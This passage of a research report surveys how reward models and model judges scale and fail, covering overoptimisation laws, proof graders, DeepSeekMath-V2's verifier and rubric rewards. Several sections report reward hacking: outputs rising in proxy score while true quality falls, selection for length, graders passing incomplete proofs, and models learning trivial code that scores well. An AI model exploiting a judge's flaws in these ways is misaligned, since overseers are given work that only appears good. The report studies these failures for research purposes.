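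The labels in that study came from people judging solutions to conflicts, not from maintainers deciding whether to merge a pull request. *MathlibPR* (2026) comes closer to that decision, with a benchmark of pull requests to libraries of formal mathematics and their actual outcomes. The model is given the changed code, diagnostic messages and the purpose of the pull request, with more information at each of three stages. It rates several aspects of the submission as good, a concern or a reason not to merge, and can answer "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient. Lean can check the proofs, so predicting the outcome should depend largely on qualities that a formal check doesn't cover.

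Merge outcomes are an imperfect standard, however, because a project may leave a good pull request unmerged when the contributor abandons it or someone else solves the problem first. A judge that correctly assessed the pull request's quality would then get the outcome wrong. The blinded decisions METR collected from maintainers would be a cleaner test, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of model judges with them.

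## How reward models change with size, data and thinking time

When a program uses a judge's scores to choose among outputs or to train a model, the outputs that the judge overrates become more common. Since 2022, researchers have measured how soon this does harm and whether a larger reward model, more data or more computation per judgement helps. Larger reward models help, but nearly all of these experiments use another model in place of human judges, and progress is slower where the better answer is a matter of taste.

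### Fitting scores to choices

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. People's preferences between pairs of answers are choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use the standard rule, the Bradley–Terry formula:

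P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training makes the average of −log P as small as possible, where P is the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. This penalty is 0.13 if the model gave that answer 88%, but 2.13 if it gave it 12%, so confident mistakes cost the most.

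A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would change none of them. The model can therefore rank answers, but no particular score means that an expert would accept the work. To estimate an acceptance rate from the scores, someone would have to collect experts' verdicts and find the score above which they usually accept.

The formula also puts everyone's preferences on one scale. If half the annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and half always prefer the longer, the best fit gives both answers the same score, even though no annotator is indifferent.

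### When higher scores mean worse answers

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used another reward model in their place. This *gold* model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected for high proxy scores and recorded how the gold scores changed.

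They used the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model wrote n answers and a program kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score was the reward for training the model.

They measured the amount of selection by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For each output of the new system, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new system is to produce it than the old one, and then averages over the outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a simple formula with natural logarithms:

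KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- For best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a describes how fast selection improves the answers at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's faults undo the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

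Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it reaches a²/(4b). The table shows this peak for made-up coefficients, with a = 1 and two values of b. One unit of reward is one standard deviation of the gold score.

| Samples, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score if b = 0.25 | Gold score if b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
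| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With b = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 with about 147 samples, and the improvement is all gone at 24 million samples. A better reward model with half that b doubles the peak score but reaches it at about 24 million samples, far more than anyone would draw for one prompt. Its practical benefit is therefore smaller than the difference between the peaks. It raises the score from 1 to 1.5 at 147 samples, and only from 0.90 to 1.13 at 16 samples.

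The peak under reinforcement learning is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its position is even more sensitive to b. The two methods' values of d aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the outputs much further from the starting model for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty on the KL divergence, like the one in the RLVR formula. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, and its effect was much like stopping the training early.

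Random errors alone can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, only half of any rise in the proxy score is real on average, but more selection would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

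The "true" or "gold" reward in this study is a score from a larger model, not from people, and it can be wrong. In one published example, a small proxy model picked the best answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples it picked a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, but here the gold model rated a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses errors of this kind, where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

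### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size, while *b* fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore helped reinforcement learning mainly by delaying the point at which the proxy's faults undid the gains.

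More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger proxies generally improved faster as data was added.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Moving a limited distance K from the starting model, measured by KL divergence,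 also limits the gain. Together, these give

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much smaller than the logarithm of the relevant data, some of the data goes to waste, and if it is much larger, further selection can only exploit the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the line explained about 95% to 96%.

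The square root in the formula is less certain than it looks from these figures. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square-root formula. The results rule out much faster growth, since a linear function of M explained only 57% for that proxy.

If the formula holds, adding more data soon helps very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about one. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times as many as in the largest experiment.

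Collecting fresh comparisons during training might be a better use of annotators' time. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times, at equal distances, would raise the final gold score under reinforcement learning by b·d·log k. With b = 0.25, d = 2 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.7 standard deviations. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes a and b stay the same in every round.

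The size of the model that writes the answers seems to matter less, although the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared two such models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker ones, and another in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with a billion.

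That second result comes from direct alignment methods, which train the writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is right. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length.

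### Right answers and preferred answers

Gao and colleagues' gold score is a single number, so it can't show whether reward models improve equally at everything. Wang and colleagues split the question into three parts. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets.

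*Adversarial* tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error, is incomplete or misses the point. All three models improved steadily on these tests as they were trained on more data. *Objective* tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in areas such as mathematics, code and science. The smallest model did not improve on any of these, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all of them.

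*Subjective* tests measure how often a model picks the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred. More forum data did not improve any model's results on these tests, and the two larger models did about equally well.

Part of the reason is that some of the test labels favour long and heavily formatted answers, while the models relied less on length and formatting as they grew and were trained on more data. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length, lists, headers and bold text, the largest model did better than the middle one on the choices of trained annotators and of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. It remained slightly behind on GPT-4's choices. Additional forum data still did not help, and they did not determine why.

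Subjective preference improved only a little with model size. The difference is easier to see after Wang and colleagues trained the models further on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows how often the models picked the right or preferred answer, with style taken into account.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 66.8% | 68.9% |
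| GPT-4's choices of the more helpful answer | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Planted factual errors | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Following exact instructions | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Code | 67.8% | 73.5% |
| Difficult science questions | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 70.3% | 79.3% |

A reward model ten times as large scored nine points higher on academic knowledge but only about two points higher on predicting people's choices. Size seems to help most on tasks that require knowledge the answers don't make obvious. The difference isn't simply between facts and taste, because the gain on planted errors was just as small.

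No model could predict people's choices with 100% accuracy, because people disagree. GDPval's graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. If Chatbot Arena users agreed equally often, and the majority were the same size on every question, a perfect predictor of the majority would match about 82% of individual choices. These users had no common guidelines, so the true ceiling is probably lower. The larger model, at 69%, may still have room to improve, but by less than the 31 points between it and 100%.

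Forum data was also more useful as preparation for other training than on its own. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on just 7,000 expert comparisons. Training it on forum data first raised its accuracy on one set of code problems from 70.5% to 78.8%. The gain was again smaller for taste, with accuracy on Chatbot Arena users' choices rising from 64.8% to 66.7%.

Accuracy during training may also explain why reward models so often overrate long answers. On forum pairs where people preferred the longer answer, the model was right 82% of the time very early in training. Its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter answer started at 57% and improved only slowly. A reward model with little training data may therefore have learned little more than to prefer longer answers, in which case best-of-n would select for length.

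### More judgements or a larger judge

An ordinary reward model gives the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A *generative* reward model writes out its judgement and can reach a different one on each attempt. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 27 billion parameters at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It writes criteria suited to the question, then critiques each answer against them and gives it a score from 1 to 10. A program adds up the scores from several attempts. In another version, a second reward model estimates which judgements are sound, and the program adds up only the scores from the better half.

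The table shows averages over several benchmarks and two of the scores that go into them. The last row shows a conventional Bradley–Terry model of the same size, trained from the same base model on all the data it could use.

| Method | Overall | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 69.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
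| Conventional reward model | 68.6 | 68.3 | 66.7 |

Summing 32 judgements gained only 0.6 points on human preference, and filtering them gained another 1.9. Liu and colleagues report a larger total gain of 4.9 points with filtering because their baseline is a single randomly drawn judgement, which averages 67.9. The baseline in the first row is the model's single most probable judgement, which is a fairer comparison for someone who can run only one.

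The conventional model did better than the generative one on human preference and correctness, even when the generative model had 32 attempts. The conventional model's overall score is lower because it did much worse on two other benchmarks. The generative model's advantage is more consistent performance across different kinds of question.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on one benchmark, adding up 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as a single judgement from a similarly trained 671-billion-parameter model. With filtering, only eight judgements from the smaller model did better than the larger one.

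If the outputs are equally long, 32 runs of the smaller model take more computation than one run of the larger, since 32 × 27 is 864. The larger model also uses only some of its parameters for each token, which widens the difference. However, a developer can run the smaller model's attempts in parallel on hardware too small for the larger model.

Reasoning for longer before each judgement was less successful. On a 300-question sample of the same benchmark, DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had not received the full training. Liu and colleagues still expect longer reasoning to help with questions that have a checkable answer.

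### Training on a judge's taste

Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't necessarily show how useful a judge is in training, because the writing model's outputs change as it learns. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* using short stories, which no program can mark as correct. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes held back for testing. It then labelled pairs of stories for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

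Some of these judges answered at once, while others reasoned first. The writing model produced two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely and the other less likely. The gold model then compared stories from different stages and runs to give each stage a chess-style Elo rating.

Larger judges generally produced better writing models, which confirms what Gao and colleagues found. This held even when the judge was larger than the writer. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, the peak rating rose from 1488 to 1719 as the judge grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, when the judge answered without reasoning first. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned first, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

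Overoptimisation also appeared. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end. With reasoning judges, larger writers peaked sooner, after about 130 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter model and 320 for the 4-billion one. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the writer's size hardly matters, but the two studies used different training methods and each tested only a few sizes.

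At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judge that answered at once produced the writer with the higher peak rating. Across all eight, the lead averaged 126 points in favour of the judges that answered at once, which on the usual Elo scale means their writers would win about two-thirds of the time.

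Two versions of a single judge showed a similar reversal. The version from step 250 of training produced a better writer than the version from step 300, although it agreed with the gold model on fewer of the fixed pairs (79.2% against 82.3%). Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on test pairs would hold up equally well under selection, but the story experiments suggest that this doesn't extend to judges trained differently.

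The judges that answered at once learned directly from the correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold model also answers at once, so it may share some preferences with the judges that do the same.

A check with a different and much larger judge supports that suspicion. Raychev and colleagues had this judge compare 80 pairs of stories from the best stages of two settings. In 42 pairs, it preferred the story by the writer trained with the judge that answered at once. If the gold ratings carried over to the new judge, that number would be about 60. The sample is too small to show which kind of judge is better for training, but most of the advantage in these two settings seems to depend on which judge compares the stories.

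The gold ratings also miss repetition across stories, which a person would see quickly. In one run with a judge that answered immediately, 94% of the stories from the best stage began with the same line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way.

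## Selecting, revising and training with a judge

METR suspects that RLVR favours checkable tasks, but it also described how the gap might close. If model judges can supply useful rewards for qualities such as good documentation, developers can train on those qualities too, and the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier. METR also saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make decent but incomplete progress on the qualities METR's tests didn't cover, so those qualities might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

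Researchers have used judges to choose among several outputs, to guide revision and to supply rewards in training. All three uses have helped models produce proofs that experts accept. There is much less evidence that they help with other kinds of work.

### Do gains on checked answers carry over?

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning that a model writes before it is an unchecked quality. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training on answers improves this reasoning as well. They used two measures:

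- *Causal importance* is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning off at each point and records how far the probability of the model's final answer changes. If it hardly changes, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
- *Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning points clearly to one answer. A second model reads the reasoning, with the answer removed, and guesses the answer with and without seeing the question. The reasoning is sufficient if the two guesses match.

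Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. Accuracy generally rose, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning seems to have been unnecessary there.

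The fault was fairly easy to fix. Training on a small set of good worked examples before RLVR raised both measures. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and left accuracy about the same. This suggests that a quality can drift when it isn't rewarded, but not that it has to. The evidence is limited mainly because the models had at most seven billion parameters and the tasks were artificial. The study also examined the models' reasoning rather than the finished work an expert would review.

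The evidence on finished code is more encouraging. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. Still, in one benchmark built from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Kadam's comparison can't show what RLVR contributed, because developers may also have trained the newer models directly on code quality. A cleaner test would be to train one model with and without RLVR and have maintainers review the code from both versions, but nobody seems to have published one.

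### Choosing among several proofs

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-n selection. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard olympiad problems and then choose among them. They tried four selection methods. The model could mark each proof right or wrong and pick any one that passed, or score each proof from 0 to 7 and pick the highest. It could also compare proofs two at a time, in a knockout tournament or in a round robin, where every proof is compared with every other. Experts then judged the chosen proofs.

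| Method | Judgements for eight proofs | Share of correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One proof, no selection | 0 | 26% |
| Separate verdicts or scores | 8 | 36% |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | about 44% |
| Round robin | 28 | 47% |

Accuracy stopped improving after five proofs with separate verdicts or scores, but was still rising at eight with the tournaments. A judge that marks each proof separately often gives several the same mark, which makes the choice between them arbitrary, while a direct comparison can still find a difference. The knockout needs no more judgements than separate marking, so its advantage comes from comparing proofs directly and not from more computation. On a wider set of 134 problems, the round robin gained 17 points.

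Selection helps less than the judge's accuracy would suggest. In a separate test, o4-mini judged about 81% of its own proofs correctly. If every proof had a 26% chance of being correct, and the judge were right 81% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs, about 60% of the proofs it passed would be correct. The actual figure was 36%, probably because correct proofs cluster on the easier problems, leaving some harder problems with no correct proof among the eight for the judge to pick.

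Selection also works fairly well for code, according to Kadam, who compared published techniques for improving code quality, using the same number of model calls for each. The baseline generated several solutions and kept the best one, ranked mainly by how few faults a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) found. It matched or beat asking for better code, planning first, self-revision and a reviewing agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, even on measures the ranking did not use. Only one of 66 techniques clearly beat this baseline on the quality the technique was meant to improve, about as many as chance would produce.

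For two of the models, however, solutions chosen from larger samples failed more of the hidden tests. This looks like overoptimisation, since the ranking gave more weight to clean code than to correct code.

### When the grader accepts a flawed proof

A judge can also say what is wrong with an answer so that the model can revise it. This works only while the judge can find the remaining faults. When it can't, the process often ends in what *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a *cognitive well*. A solver writes a proof, a grader lists its faults, and the solver revises the proof until the grader finds no more. Each revision removes only faults that the grader can detect, so the final version may still be wrong in ways that the grader misses.

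On 28 of the 30 problems in the harder set from Luong and colleagues' benchmark, an earlier program of this kind produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. Human experts gave the program only 24% of the available points.

In one case, the accepted solution proved only that 1/x was the sole possible answer of a certain type, and its text explicitly acknowledged that other types hadn't been ruled out. The grader still passed this incomplete solution five times. Dang and colleagues attribute such failures to a loophole in the grader's instructions. The loophole may be that a solution with only proven claims contains no false step, even if it doesn't answer the question.

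Their remedy is to take the doubtful step out of the proof and test it separately:

1. The model writes about four solutions, and a strict grader lists the gaps in each. A solution that gets full marks in three separate gradings is accepted.
2. If none does, the model states the missing steps of the best attempts as conjectures, together with their negations.
3. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the original proof, try to prove each conjecture and its negation.
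4. The solvers try again with whatever has been proved. One of them starts from scratch, in case the others are all following the same wrong idea.

Suppose a proof depends on an unproved claim that a certain function never repeats a value. A grader who has just read three pages of plausible argument may accept the gap as a small omission. A fresh copy of the model asked to prove the opposite might find a case where the function does repeat a value, and the solver then has to give up that approach.

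With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program scored 87.6% on the 30 problems at an average cost of about $9 each. With Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single call to the same model. An automatic grader with reference solutions produced all these scores. Experts marked one run with each of two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and their marks agreed closely with the automatic ones. That makes the newer scores more believable, although nobody has confirmed them by hand.

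More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Dang and colleagues removed the conjecture step from the Gemini 2.5 Pro version and let it use up to 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full program used on its hardest problem. It scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full program.

They also found that the grader that agreed best with human marks was not the most useful for revision. The table compares three graders, counting a proof as good if people gave it at least six points out of seven. The last two columns are this report's own calculation, which assumes that one draft in five is good, that drafts are independent and that the program stops at the first draft the grader passes.

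| Grader | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Exact agreement with human marks | Accepted proofs that are good | Drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% | 52% | 3.5 |
| Strict, shown other attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Built to match human marks, shown a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% | 43% | 2.3 |

Exact agreement means choosing the same grade band out of four. The strict grader is the best of the three for revision, although it agrees with people least often, because a false pass ends the search with a bad proof while a false fail only leads to another draft. In practice, each draft responds to the grader's negative feedback on the last one, so the drafts aren't independent and the real share of good proofs is probably lower for all three graders.

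Revising code against an automatic critic has a similar weakness. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to a static analyser, the revised code had fewer reported problems than code chosen by best-of-n selection, but a model judge rated it lower for every model tested.

### Training a proof writer with a verifier

When a judge supplies rewards, its faults matter more because the rewards change the model itself. The most detailed public account of such training is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained a model to write proofs, find faults in them and repair them.

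They began with the judge, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its prediction and s is the mathematicians' score.

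Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof at 0 can get the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier assigned those ratings, so they are weaker evidence than a mathematician's check would be.

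Next they trained the proof writer, or generator, which has to give both a proof and an honest assessment of it. Its reward is

R = 0.76·(score of the proof) + 0.24·(accuracy of the score it gave itself) × (quality of its self-assessment),

provided that the output has the right format. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct.

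A model that can't tell whether its proof is correct or fatally flawed should then claim success only if it estimates that the proof is more likely than not to be correct. If q is the chance that the proof is correct, claiming success earns q on average, while reporting a fatal flaw earns at most 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), and the two are equal at q = 50%. This rule is better than always claiming success, but a mathematician would want to be much more than 50% sure before announcing a proof.

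As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced them with extra computation. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

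The procedure works because an error is easier to confirm than to find. If one analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle error, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent analyses will detect it. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error at all, repetition won't help, and the procedure will label the flawed proof as correct and train the next verifier on that wrong label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't say how often.

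They tested the finished model with increasing amounts of computation:

- *One attempt.* On 91 problems of the standard of a Chinese national contest, the model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas.
- *Repeated revision.* On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, its scores rose as it revised its proofs up to seven times. The proofs that it rated highest itself scored better than average.
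- *Large-scale search.* The program kept 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The final proofs solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam.

Mathematicians marked only the search results. The model's own verifier scored the other two tests, and the generator was trained to score well on that verifier, so its scores may be too high. The mathematicians' marks are good evidence that the whole system writes valid proofs, but they don't show how much of the success came from training and how much from the search. The search can require more than 65,000 analyses per problem. Dang and colleagues put the search's maximum cost at about $3,000 per problem, more than 300 times the average cost of their own program.

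### Rubrics as rewards

A proof either works or it doesn't, but a good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, safe and clear. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on such questions by writing a separate rubric for each one. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (Σ wⱼcⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

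One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to each of two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose) and 0.7 to each of three important ones (the reason for a partial dose, the working and the patient's data). An optional criterion has a weight of 0.3, and a warning against overcorrection has a weight of 0.9.

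An answer that does the calculation well but recommends the full 780 units could score up to 45%. One that recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but leaves out the calculation, would score 49%. A doctor would presumably see a much larger difference between them. In a weighted sum, several minor virtues can offset a serious fault, whereas a maintainer or a doctor would reject the answer. This may partly explain why the version with one overall score did better in most tests.

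Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
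| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics and reference answers both helped, but much of their benefit seems to overlap. A rubric added about eight points when the judge had no reference answer and about four when it had one. Rubrics written by a model worked as well as those written by physicians, provided the model saw a good answer first. Someone still has to supply that answer, which is harder for new research than for a medical question with an established treatment.

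No physician read the trained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A separate test on multiple-choice science questions avoids this problem because the answers are known. There, training with rubrics beat training with a plain judge's rating by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

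Later work combines judges with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using rubrics for open questions and verifiable rewards for closed ones worked better than using either alone. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge ranks only the answers that pass the check, and the better-reasoned ones get a larger reward. In the olympiad example, the answer g(x) = 5x would then get a larger reward with a proof than without one.

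Judges can also improve the checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a judge to remove coding tasks with unsuitable tests before training. Some of those tests were unrelated to the task described, and others required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

Someone still needs to confirm that experts prefer the results of these methods. Kadam's review of 628 studies found that models trained on a single automatic measure of code quality sometimes learned to write trivial code that scored well. No study from 2026 seems to have trained a model on rubrics and then had experts judge its work without knowing which model wrote it.

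### OpenAI's claim about hard-to-verify tasks

When OpenAI announced its result on the 2025 IMO, its researchers said they had developed general techniques that make models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. If that is right, these techniques should also narrow the gap for documentation, research papers and design.

OpenAI disclosed little about how its methods work. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), team members Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu describe reinforcement learning only in general terms. They say the model could think for hours and the team found a way to grade outputs that have no single right answer, but not what graded them or what the grader learned from. Hsu says the methods were not in GPT-5 but OpenAI was applying them beyond mathematics.

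Sceptics replied that proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-verify task, because trained readers can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. They also pointed out that OpenAI's published proofs were badly written, with terse prose and many incomplete sentences, and that writing quality really is hard to verify. Wei partly concedes the first point. He told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective", whereas readers of poetry would disagree more.

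The dispute is partly about what "hard to verify" means. Proofs were hard to verify in the sense that no program could grade informal ones cheaply and reliably until model judges became good at it. But the sceptics seem right that success on proofs is little evidence of success on tasks where experts disagree. OpenAI's later models do better on many kinds of professional work, but outsiders can't count that as confirmation without knowing which models used these methods.

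### From proofs to matters of taste

Disagreement among experts makes training on their judgements more expensive. Two experts agreed on 90% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, while graders agreed on 71% of comparisons in GDPval and 58% in ProofRank's test of conciseness. If each expert departs at random from a majority view, a single expert would match that view on about 95% of proofs. Matching it as often by majority vote would take about five experts for GDPval and about 15 for conciseness, which is expensive but possible. If experts instead disagree because they want different things, more judgements won't produce a standard that satisfies them all.

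DeepSeek's automatic labelling may be harder to transfer to tasks like story writing. It relies on a second model being able to confirm a reported fault, which is possible for a proof because a gap is either there or not. If one judge marks a story as dull, a second can only agree or disagree. Adding more judges would then measure the models' shared taste, which may differ from readers' taste. Raychev and colleagues' story writer is a warning, since nearly all its stories in one run opened with the same line.

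Many of the maintainers' objections are more like pointing out a gap in a proof than calling a story dull. Anyone can confirm that the grapheme-cluster submission lacks documentation and does not use a helper function that the library already has. A judge could report such faults, a second model could confirm them, and training could reward their absence, much as it does for proofs. This process would have more difficulty settling whether code is too wordy or a research finding is interesting. The results on proofs therefore give reason to expect progress on faults that a reviewer can point to, but they are much weaker evidence about work that experts reject for lack of taste or judgement.
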